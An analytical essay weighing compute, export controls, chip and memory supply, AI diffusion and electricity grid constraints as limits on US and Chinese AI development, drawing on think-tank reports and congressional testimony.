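# Compute, energy, talent or algorithms: what limits the United States and China in AI?

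## What does it mean for one input to be the binding constraint?

The United States and China lead the world in building advanced AI, and each government treats the other as its main rival. Analysts disagree about what holds each country back. Advocates of export controls (US rules that require a licence to supply certain chips, chipmaking tools or computing services to China) point to chips. Others point to electricity. The research firm Rhodium Group, in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, describes energy supply and transmission as "the core binding constraints" on building AI data centers outside China. The debate also covers China's many AI researchers and the algorithms Chinese companies use to get more out of their hardware. Some scholars think the contest depends mainly on how widely firms, offices and households use AI.

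Most of these claims can be true at once, because the scarce input can differ between the two countries and from one purpose to another.

### How the inputs combine

The AI models discussed here are very large sets of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, thousands of chips process text and other data, often for weeks or months, and adjust the parameters until the model performs well. Inference means running the finished model, either to answer a person's question or to power an agent, a program that works through a long task with little supervision. A developer pays for a training run once but pays for inference as long as the model is in use, and the inference bill grows with every new user.

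Both activities use compute, the computing capacity available for AI, which depends on the number of AI chips and the power of each. Because chips differ greatly in power, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. One unit is the rated performance of an H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia, so a chip rated at twice that speed counts as two. The unit is useful but crude, because it measures only processing performance. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that Chinese chips would probably stay well behind Nvidia's in memory capacity and memory bandwidth as well as in processing performance.

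Chips need electricity to run and to stay cool, so a data center needs a grid connection or its own generators. Researchers find better algorithms, which raise algorithmic efficiency, the amount of capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. One example from Chan's testimony is the "mixture-of-experts" design, in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each word or fragment of a word, and so needs less compute at inference.

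Money can buy some of each input, and China's companies have less of it. Chan compared Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years with the $650 billion that four American companies then planned to spend in 2026 alone.

### The definition, and an invented example

A binding constraint is the input that would raise a country's AI output the most if the country had a little more of it. Which input is binding depends on the country, the goal and the date.

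The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a country's AI output equals its chips or its power, whichever is smaller, multiplied by its algorithmic efficiency. One unit of power runs one unit of chips, and efficiency starts at 1 in both countries. The United States has 10 units of chips and 9 of power, while China has 1 unit of chips and 20 of power.

| Change, made in both countries | US output | China's output | Ratio |
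|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 1 | 9 to 1 |
| One more unit of power | 10 | 1 | 10 to 1 |
| One more unit of chips | 9 | 2 | 4.5 to 1 |
| Efficiency doubles | 18 | 2 | 9 to 1 |

Power is the binding constraint for the United States here, and chips are for China. China has more than twice as much power as the United States, but an extra unit wouldn't help it, because it lacks the chips to use 19 of the 20 units it already has. So we learn little about which country can run more AI by comparing only their power grids. The United States is just one unit of power short of what its chips can use, so a second extra unit would be wasted unless it also got more chips.

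Efficiency differs from both because it multiplies whatever a country has, so a gain that the two countries share leaves the ratio at 9 to 1. If efficiency doubled only in China, the ratio would become 9 to 2, just as it would if China doubled its chips. The effect of a new technique on the ratio therefore depends largely on whether it stays inside the company that found it. Since a 1% gain in efficiency is worth as much as 1% more chips, a country short of chips needs to compare which costs less.

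The model is too simple. Inputs can partly substitute for each other, but taking the smaller of two numbers assumes they can't. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, links large numbers of weaker chips into systems that perform well but, by Chan's account, use power less efficiently than American ones. This uses more electricity, which China has, to make up for the lower quality of its chips. Companies can also rent computing power in another country, so the chips within a country's borders are not its whole supply.

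The binding constraint can also change. A new power plant can relieve an electricity shortage and make chips the constraint again, and a new chip factory can do the reverse. The inputs also reinforce one another. *Beyond the Benchmarks* (JPMorganChase, 2026) points out that wider use of models generates data, which goes into later models. A finding about the binding constraint in December 2026 therefore applies to adding one more unit of an input, and may not hold for adding a hundred more.

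### Output of what?

The example doesn't define "AI output", and neither does much of the public argument. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five separate races between the two countries, including a race to innovate and races to bring AI into national security organizations and into the economy. Three goals matter most for the question of inputs.

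A country may want to train the best model, which means a frontier model, one among the most capable that exist at the time. That takes a great many good chips in the hands of a few developers, along with some exceptional researchers. Or it may want to run models at scale, for hundreds of millions of people and a growing number of agents. Here total compute counts for more than the size of the largest cluster, and cheap inference counts for a lot. Or it may want diffusion, the spread of AI through firms, government and daily life. A hospital or a parts supplier can often manage with a model somewhat behind the best. What it may lack is an engineer who can fit the model to its work. (Diffusion doesn't escape the need for compute, since every firm that adopts AI adds to the demand for inference.)

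Chinese policy leans heavily toward diffusion. Chan testified that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI to improve a wide range of industries and services, rather than to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. A national plan from 2017 and the newer "AI Plus" initiative direct AI into manufacturing, healthcare, drug discovery, education and government services. Under AI Plus, China's State Council wants AI agents, applications and devices to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% around the end of the decade. Rhodium Group calls these targets vague and hard to quantify, which seems fair, since it is unclear what a factory would have to do to count as using AI. The latest Five-Year Plan also prioritizes "embodied AI", meaning AI in robots and other machines, where China can draw on its suppliers of batteries, sensors and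 electric vehicles.

It is hard to tell how far this is a free choice. Chan attributes it partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to the shortage of large-scale compute and capital, and a government that cannot get enough chips has a reason to favour goals that need fewer of them. Not all Chinese companies share the official emphasis. DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about reaching AGI, and Zhipu AI's founder, Tang Jie, recommitted the company to it in a July memo that Rhodium Group cites. Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, leave open which goal China is pursuing. Their scenarios include one in which China races for the frontier and another in which it puts adoption first and occasionally produces a large model, partly to keep the United States focused on the frontier.

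### Ding's argument that diffusion decides

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that diffusion matters most in the AI race, which would make China's emphasis on it important. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), he writes that the United States is training for a sprint to AGI when it should prepare for a "diffusion marathon".

The argument starts with general-purpose technologies, which can spread through a whole economy, as electricity did. Such a technology raises productivity only once many industries use it. Sustained productivity growth gives a country economic power over the decades, which in turn brings military and diplomatic power. So the country that best spreads the technology through its own economy gains the most, even if another country invented it.

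Ding bases this on three historical cases, which he summarized in an interview with Kuo (*Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, 2025): the First Industrial Revolution, the Second, during which the United States became the leading economic power, and the rivalry between the United States and Japan over information technology. In each, he says, several advanced economies competed over the founding breakthroughs, and the country that spread them to every sector pulled ahead. Education and training that gave many people the relevant engineering skills made the difference. Spreading a technology this way is slow. In an interview with the *South China Morning Post*, reposted as *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding noted that electrification raised American productivity only four decades after the first electric dynamo, because complementary inventions such as steam turbines had to come first.

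On this view, the input to watch is a broad base of competent engineers, with good channels between the leading laboratories and ordinary firms, rather than chips or star researchers. In *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, testimony to a US congressional commission, Ding (2023) tried to measure how the two countries compare. He sorted the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index into innovation indicators, such as the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three firms, and diffusion indicators, such as the links between businesses and universities. He then averaged each country's world rank within each group.

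| Average world rank (lower is better) | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation capacity | 11.9 | 13.8 |
| Diffusion capacity | 26.9 | 47.2 |

China ranked close to the United States on innovation but about 20 places behind on diffusion. Ding calls this a "diffusion deficit" and compares China with the Soviet Union, whose technological strength outsiders overrated after the Second World War because they looked at its breakthroughs. Ding also found that 159 American universities and 29 Chinese ones employed at least one researcher with a paper at a leading AI conference in 2020–2021.

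These numbers date from before most people had used a chatbot, and the ranks measure science and technology in general. They are decent evidence that China had a weakness in spreading technology, but poor evidence about how it is spreading AI in 2026. People also draw opposite conclusions from the same theory, and which is nearer the truth depends on adoption. Ding inferred in 2023 that the American lead should endure. Chan, who also expects the long-run winner to be whoever best turns AI into broad economic gains, sees China advancing quickly through cheap open models and deep integration of AI into industry.

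### How widely each country uses AI

The adoption figures conflict. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts American AI use at 31.3% of people aged 15 to 64, which ranks 21st in the world. China is not among its top 25 economies. An earlier round of the same estimates put use at 26.3% in the United States and 15.4% in China in November 2025. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the think tank CSIS, converted those shares into about 58 million American users and 150 million Chinese users.

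China's official count is far higher. According to Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026), the China Internet Network Information Center found over 700 million users at the end of June 2026, more than half the population. Seven months of growth cannot plausibly explain a more than fourfold difference. Some of it probably comes from method. Microsoft scales up usage data from its own platforms, and Our World in Data, in *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), warns that coverage is limited in parts of China. China has more users than the United States on either count, but it is unclear whether it has more per person, because the Chinese 50% and Microsoft's 31.3% for the United States come from different measurements.

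The number of people using AI is a weak test of Ding's argument, which concerns productive work. Three-quarters of the users in the Chinese survey used AI to answer questions. Business use is a better test. The US Census Bureau surveys firms every two weeks, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows the share using AI rising from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. AI use is much more common in larger firms. A chart of the same survey in Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026) shows that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more staff use AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49.

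Firms can also use AI only lightly. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. AI was in active use at 69% of their firms, yet nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. That looks like the early stretch of Ding's marathon, though executives answering at the start of 2026 had seen only weaker models than those now on sale. China's AI Plus targets don't provide a comparable measure of what firms there have done.

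### The case for the frontier

The opposing view to Ding's is that a large enough lead in capability makes slow adoption a minor problem. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the benefit from AI is the share of work that uses it multiplied by its quality. A country that uses AI of quality 10 in 30% of its work gets a benefit of 3.0, while a country that uses AI of quality 4 in 60% of its work gets 2.4. If the leader's AI were only of quality 5, its benefit would be 1.5, and it would fall behind. Both the size of the lead and how long it lasts therefore matter.

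Some uses of AI hardly need diffusion. Anthropic's Mythos model finds software flaws that the best human experts had missed, and JPMorganChase argues that such a model could widen the capability gap between countries overnight. An intelligence agency could use it with a small staff, whatever the national adoption rate. In the 2023 testimony, Ding limits the diffusion argument mainly to long-run economic growth and concedes that it may be right to put breakthroughs first when judging military power or control of supply chains.

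A more radical possibility is that AI improves AI. Frontier laboratories already use their models to speed up work on the next ones, which Rhodium Group describes as an early form of "recursive self-improvement". If each model helps the next arrive sooner, the leading country could extend its lead, and might then spread its better AI faster too. If AI could design its own complementary inventions, the four decades that electricity took would be a poor guide to how long AI will take. Sullivan and Feldman accept that diffusion still matters if catching up is hard, but in that case they would give more weight to protecting the inputs and know-how that let advances compound.

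Leads have been short so far, which supports Ding on that point. Chan put the best Chinese models several months or more behind the American frontier in April, and Rhodium Group expected China to match Mythos within months. As long as a follower can catch up that quickly, it can adopt nearly the best AI without having built it, and the skills of its ordinary engineers may well matter more than its largest training run. If self-improvement stretched the lead to several years, training compute would matter far more, and a chip shortage would hurt China much more than it does now.

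## How far do chips hold China back?

Huawei makes more AI chips than any other Chinese company, and Nvidia dominates the American market, so comparing them gives a first idea of how much compute each country can produce. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful.

| 2026 estimate | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's advantage |
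|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9 times |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 | 6.6 times |
| Total H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million | 26 times |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, each about a seventh as powerful, so it produces roughly 1/25 as much compute. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, its output is at most 6% of Nvidia's.

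H100-equivalents leave out memory speed, which often matters more than arithmetic speed for inference. Huawei's best 2026 chip, the Ascend 950DT, has half the memory speed of Nvidia's B300 and probably costs about half as much, so a buyer would get similar memory speed per dollar from either. But Huawei's software is less mature, so more of its chips' rated performance goes unused. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, it had to go back to Nvidia even though Huawei sent engineers to help.

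### Memory now, weaker chips later

An AI chip combines logic, which does the arithmetic, with memory, which supplies the data. The best chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked so that it can supply data fast enough to keep the logic working. China produces little HBM. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026, Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM. About 510,000 use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers brought in, and the other 750,000 use slower, more ordinary memory.

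Huawei designed the slower-memory chips for the stage of inference in which a model processes the prompt. They are less suited to generating the answer, which requires the chip to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly.

China's supply of foreign HBM is running down. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks in late 2024, shortly before American controls on HBM took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. Huawei would then depend on smuggling and on CXMT, China's largest memory maker, which is only beginning to produce HBM in quantity. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output that year.

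More memory would therefore raise Huawei's output the most today. By 2028 the weakness of its chips will matter about as much. Epoch AI splits the gap between the companies into the amount of usable HBM each has and the amount of compute each gets from a gigabyte of it:

| Nvidia's advantage if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
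| Total output | about 200 times | about 100 times |

The 2026 total is much larger than 25 because it leaves out the stockpile, smuggled memory and the chips with slower memory. China's new memory factories should close much of the first gap, but the second more than triples as Nvidia's chips improve. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supply to it in 2028, which would cost over $40 billion, it would make only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

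Huawei's chips are weaker mainly because its manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. SMIC fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC will fit into the same area of Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Huawei can compensate by putting more silicon in each chip and linking up to 8,192 chips in one system. But bigger chips have more defects, and distant chips in a system that large cannot all exchange data at full speed.

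Huawei's long-term plan is to stack layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It expects to use this in AI chips from 2030, while Nvidia should ship stacked chips with denser transistors in 2028. Huawei sped up its plans in September. It now aims for a sevenfold improvement over two generations of chips, partly by designing them for less precise arithmetic, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). Somala and Bye still expect Huawei to be around four years behind Nvidia in 2030.

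### How the controls developed

American export controls account for much of this. The Biden administration described its approach as a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict limits on a few technologies. In August 2022 officials told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reports that the officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could get H100s. Broader controls followed in October.

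Nvidia kept designing chips that stayed just within the rules. The October 2022 limits covered processing performance and the speed of links between chips, so Nvidia sold China versions with slower links, the A800 and H800. The US government restricted those a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20. It had about 15% of the H200's processing power, but its very fast memory made it good at inference. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before the Trump administration stopped sales in April 2025.

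The Biden administration also expanded the controls in December 2024, restricting HBM and more of the tools for making it, and adding 140 companies and other organizations to its trade blacklist, the Entity List (CSIS, *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*). In *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* (Welch and Schneider, 2024), a discussion with Gregory Allen of CSIS and Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, the participants were unimpressed, partly because they worried that Chinese stockpiling had already made the rules somewhat obsolete. The 13 million stacks suggest that they were right about the following two years, though a stockpile only delays the shortage.

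Later in 2025, the Trump administration reversed its H20 ban and allowed sales to approved customers in return for a share of the revenue. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* describes this arrangement as a way to keep some leverage through controlled access. In January 2026 the administration went further, with a new rule for chips as powerful as the H200. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that officials would now review licence applications case by case instead of presuming they would refuse them. The conditions include independent testing in the United States and screening of customers by the Chinese buyer. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency responsible for export controls, said in the agency's announcement that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem."

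US policy reversed direction in November 2026. A new rule restricts Chinese firms' renting of computing power in data centers abroad (Haslam, 2026, *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*). According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, the rule also requires licences for five countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, from which chips are likely to reach China. It also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. Congress may go further with bills such as the Remote Access Security Act and the MATCH Act.

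### The chips China gets from elsewhere

Because the rules had so many gaps and reversals, China has much more compute than its own factories could have supplied. ChinaTalk tried to count all of it, before the November rule:

| Source of China's compute | Median estimate, in H100-equivalents | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
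| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

About two-thirds of China's compute came from foreign chips. A separate ChinaTalk estimate worked backwards from the compute that Chinese models seem to need and also came to about 2.8 million. That agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk is confident only that its figure is right to within a factor of ten. Chinese chips also contain foreign parts. Huawei's main chip in 2025, for example, used TSMC logic and Korean memory.

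Smuggling may be much larger than the table suggests. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* puts this at up to 1.5 million chips. Even if each had only the computing power of an H100, 1.5 million chips would exceed the top of ChinaTalk's range.

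Some of the evidence comes from trade statistics. The value of servers that China records as arriving from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan records sending to China. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so the gap probably consists of servers that travelled through other countries. Many of these would be ordinary servers, which are legal. But those that came through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, and Nanos and colleagues argue that only AI servers cost that much. This evidence is indirect, though it is hard to think of another explanation for the price.

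Remote access to restricted chips was mostly legal until November. A Chinese company could rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia that it couldn't import. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reported that by August American officials were assessing the extent of these rentals. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which relays the *South China Morning Post*, includes a forecast that this rented compute will grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

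ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use chips rented abroad for large training runs, because data takes too long to travel that far. This seems wrong to me as a general rule, since the chips in a training run need fast links to each other rather than to engineers in Beijing. Chinese restrictions on sending data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

The new rule has already had some effect. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and some data center operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. The Commerce Department also put Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers, on the Entity List on November 23, along with six other Southeast Asian entities. Rhodium Group says officials had delayed that listing for months. According to Nanos and colleagues,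 the rule still allows a Chinese company to build a data center in the United States and use it from China.

### How large is the national gap?

Once these other sources are included, the American advantage looks much smaller than 25 times. Rhodium Group compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent, and puts the gap at about six or seven times. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, also puts it at roughly seven. ChinaTalk compares its figure of 2.8 million H100-equivalents for China with about 20 million from the leading chip designers worldwide, which leaves everyone else with about six times as much as China.

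These ratios measure slightly different things. The last one includes Europe, Japan and other countries, so the United States alone would have less than six times China's compute on those numbers. Rhodium's measure leaves out chips that American companies run abroad, so it probably understates the American advantage. All the ratios count chips in use, while the 25-fold gap compares two companies' production in one year. If China lost access to foreign chips, the ratio of chips in use would move toward the production gap as older chips wore out.

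A gap of six or seven times still leaves China short of compute, but it means that the controls have limited its compute much less than they have limited its chip industry.

### The case for controls and the case for selling

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that people misjudge the controls by looking mainly at semiconductors, because the aim is to limit China's progress in AI. On this view, the policy should be judged by whether Chinese developers have less compute than they would have had without it, so a better Huawei chip does not in itself mean the controls have failed.

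Supporters of controls think compute will largely decide who leads. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) argues that efficient Chinese models such as DeepSeek-R1 haven't changed this. A country with more compute can train larger models, serve more users, and run more of the experiments that lead to efficient algorithms, which may extend its lead. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, makes a similar case and notes that Nvidia's advantage per chip could reach 17 times by 2027.

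Anthropic, the American AI company, says the opportunity to secure a large lead won't last long. It wants tighter limits on Chinese labs' access to compute and on their use of American models to train their own. Part of the reason is the prospect of recursive self-improvement. Rhodium Group points out that the argument also applies to safety: if self-improving AI is dangerous enough for the United States to slow down, the country can only risk doing so if China does too.

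Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. An H200 is about as fast at arithmetic as an H100, so delivering them all would add some 70% to ChinaTalk's total for China. Making them would also use manufacturing capacity that Nvidia needs for newer chips. IFP calculates that, for each H200 exported, the lost production of newer B200s would have provided 1.7 times as much processing performance.

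Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that tighter controls would speed up China's self-reliance, and that selling chips would keep China dependent on the United States. Nvidia would profit from those sales, just as Anthropic would benefit from weaker Chinese competitors. But controls could plausibly have the effect Huang describes, because Chinese developers who can't get Nvidia chips use Huawei's, find faults in its software and help fix them. Epoch AI thinks this could improve Huawei's chips faster than their specifications suggest, though the process is only beginning. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* adds that the controls cost American firms money, and that foreign suppliers can replace them when allied governments have looser rules.

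Huawei's behavior supports part of this. It used TSMC logic and Korean memory while it could get them, and moved toward Chinese suppliers as access became harder. But the replacements are worse. Huawei shrank each logic die in the Ascend 950 by about 40%, probably because too many of the large dies SMIC makes are defective. The version with slower memory has half the bandwidth of the previous chip. The controls seem to have made Huawei more self-reliant but less capable than it would have been without them.

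Selling chips probably would not have stopped the effort either. Huawei first released its chip software in 2018, four years before the October 2022 controls, and it was producing two generations of AI chips while Nvidia was legally selling H20s. Beijing is trying to do without American chips, according to Rhodium Group, even though Chinese companies still want them. Huang's plan requires the Chinese government to let its companies become dependent on American chips, which it has little reason to do.

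Huawei also has enough customers for now. China's memory makers can't meet the demand from the country's chip designers, so this year Huawei can't make extra chips to fill most of the orders that Nvidia loses because of export controls. This could change as more Chinese HBM becomes available. Around 2028, extra Nvidia sales might take business from Huawei, which would strengthen Huang's argument.

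### Two paths to 2030

Rhodium Group's December 2026 scenarios show how much depends on Chinese production. In one, President Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent compute from the large American cloud companies. In the other, the government enforces the limits on remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

| US compute as a multiple of China's | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
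|---|---|---|---|
| A deal on access | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement gives the United States a larger advantage in every column. Enforcement makes the most difference if Chinese chip production grows slowly, because China then has few chips of its own to replace the foreign ones it loses.

Huang in effect argues that the choice of policy affects how fast Chinese production grows. If enforcement made it grow quickly, and a deal would have kept it slow, the gap in 2030 would be five times under either policy. Enforcement would still have given the United States a larger lead before 2030, which could matter a great deal if AI was by then doing most AI research. Quick growth also looks hard to achieve. Even under a very optimistic forecast for Chinese memory, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would make only 12% to 18% as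 much in 2030 as Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent mix of the two policies, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and because the influence of technology executives in the White House is changing. Beijing would keep pursuing self-reliance in the meantime.

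## Does electricity hold the United States back?

The United States has far more AI chips than China, but many people in the industry warn that it won't have enough electricity to run them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that power would probably be the biggest constraint on the supply of AI. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, told a House committee in April 2025 that American data centers would need another 29 gigawatts by 2027, about the output of 29 large nuclear reactors. That July, White House AI adviser David Sacks co-signed an action plan that contrasted America's stagnant energy capacity with China's fast-growing grid.

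Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in late 2025 that the company had "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". According to TechRadar, he blamed a lack of "warm shells", meaning buildings ready to supply the chips with power. CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”* goes further and calls power "the significant binding constraint on AI progress". If power were the binding constraint in every country, China should be well ahead, because it has much more electricity.

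### How much power each country is adding

China added 543 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, including 315 of solar and 119 of wind, according to official data in The Star's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026). Wolf Street reports that American developers plan to add 86 gigawatts in 2026, over half of it solar. Finishing all of it would set an American record, but would still add less than a sixth of what China added in 2025.

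China also uses more than twice as much electricity as the United States generates. Its consumption passed 10,000 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to S&P Global. American generation was about 4,528 terawatt-hours, up 3% from the year before, according to official data reported in *WHOOSH Goes Demand for Electricity* (Richter, 2026). It had barely grown between 2007 and 2021 because more efficient equipment offset the added demand from a growing economy.

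Nobody knows exactly how much of this electricity data centers use. The US Energy Information Administration proposed an annual survey of them only on November 27, 2026, to replace estimates with figures from each facility (Voltgrid News, *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey*, 2026). Data centers worldwide used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA), which expects their use to double by 2030 (IEA, *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*).

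Forecasts for the United States are higher and keep rising. The research firm BNEF expects American data centers to need 194 gigawatts by 2035, up from the 106 it forecast seven months earlier (James, 2026, *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*). AI data centers alone could need 100 gigawatts by 2030 if the trend continues, according to Epoch AI's guide *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). All of American industry used an average of 120 gigawatts in 2025.

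### Why new capacity is not power at a site

Capacity is the most that a power plant can produce, and solar panels produce nothing at night. Wind and solar made up 47.3% of China's capacity at the end of 2025 but generated only 22% of its electricity that year, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). China therefore gained less power than the 543 gigawatts suggest, but the same applies to America's 86 gigawatts, so accounting for this narrows the gap only a little.

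Data centers run day and night, so grid planners care about firm capacity, the power a plant can reliably supply when the grid is under most strain. Each new solar farm adds less firm capacity than the one before because they all generate at the same hours. Similarly, once a grid has enough four-hour batteries to cover brief shortages, another adds little because the remaining risk comes from longer shortages.

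*US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), from Dylan Patel's company SemiAnalysis, estimates how much firm capacity the United States has to spare. It subtracts peak demand and the required emergency reserve from each region's firm capacity. SemiAnalysis estimates that the country is adding barely 15 gigawatts of firm capacity a year, while new data centers will need 21 gigawatts in 2026. It expects no spare capacity to be left by 2027. PJM, which runs the grid across much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, is already about 6.5 gigawatts short for 2027–28. It has secured a reserve of 14.4%, against a target of 20%.

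*What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) argues instead that the United States has enough electricity and that the problem is connecting data centers to it. The two views are closer than they look, because the shortage occurs mainly at times of peak demand. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the grid would have 76 gigawatts to spare if data centers partly shut down at those times, cutting their annual use by 0.25%. That equals about 22 hours of complete shutdown a year. This would be a cheap solution if operators and regulators could agree on how to do it, but so far few data centers work this way.

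### What delays an American site

Before connecting a new power plant or data center, a grid operator has to study how it will change the flow of electricity and whether the grid needs upgrades. These studies have a long backlog. Gillett reports that the median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) report in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, also from SemiAnalysis, that the wait for data centers has reached seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas. Utilities also miss their own deadlines, so a developer that expects 500 megawatts in 2027 may learn later that it won't get them until 2029.

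The utility is often waiting for equipment. Gas turbines and large transformers now take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months, so a new gas plant takes at least four years instead of two. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the United States to add less than 10 gigawatts of gas power a year in 2026 and 2027. Some American companies get around the shortage by buying from China. Elon Musk's xAI, for instance, probably uses transformers or circuit breakers made by the Chinese manufacturer Sieyuan. Skilled workers are scarce too. The chairman of Delta Electronics, a Taiwanese maker of power equipment, said in October that shortages of power and of technicians for high-voltage direct-current systems were slowing American construction (Tu, 2026, *Power shortages slow AI data-center builds as Delta expands HVDC, SOFC*).

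Permits and local opposition can delay even a rich company. Oracle planned to power its New Mexico campus with its own gas turbines to avoid waiting for the grid. But state officials found that the turbines could emit too much nitrogen oxide for the type of permit Oracle wanted, and the plan drew about 7,155 public comments. In April 2026 Oracle switched to fuel cells, which pollute less but still need gas. New Mexico had already refused in March to let the pipeline for that gas cross state land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review. Oracle told investors in June to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, while Knuhtsen and colleagues expect the site to get its first power in 2029.

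Lawmakers in at least 12 states had proposed moratoriums on new data centers by April 2026, and Maine's governor vetoed what would have been the first statewide ban. So far, moratoriums have mattered less than the New Mexico permits, because Maine had under 5 megawatts of data centers planned and most of the other moratoriums also cover places where developers had little in progress. Korolov (2026), in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting*, expects moratoriums to stall more projects.

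### Paying to avoid the wait

Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI. A one-gigawatt site running at full power all year would use 8.76 terawatt-hours, which would cost about $700 million at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Chips cost far more than electricity. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, should draw 1.2 gigawatts and, according to Gillett, cost well over $40 billion, or at least $33 billion per gigawatt. Most of that is for chips. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?*, an older estimate, put chips at $20 billion of the $30 billion cost of a one-gigawatt site. Spread over five years, $33 billion is $6.6 billion a year, more than nine times the electricity bill. If the price of electricity doubled, the yearly cost of the site and its electricity would rise by only about 10%.

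A delay costs much more. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say that Anthropic's prices imply tens of billions of dollars of revenue a year from each gigawatt. Even if a gigawatt brought in only $10 billion a year, a company would lose more revenue from a one-month delay than it would pay for a year's electricity. So developers will pay a lot to get power sooner, and the wait is a bigger obstacle than the price.

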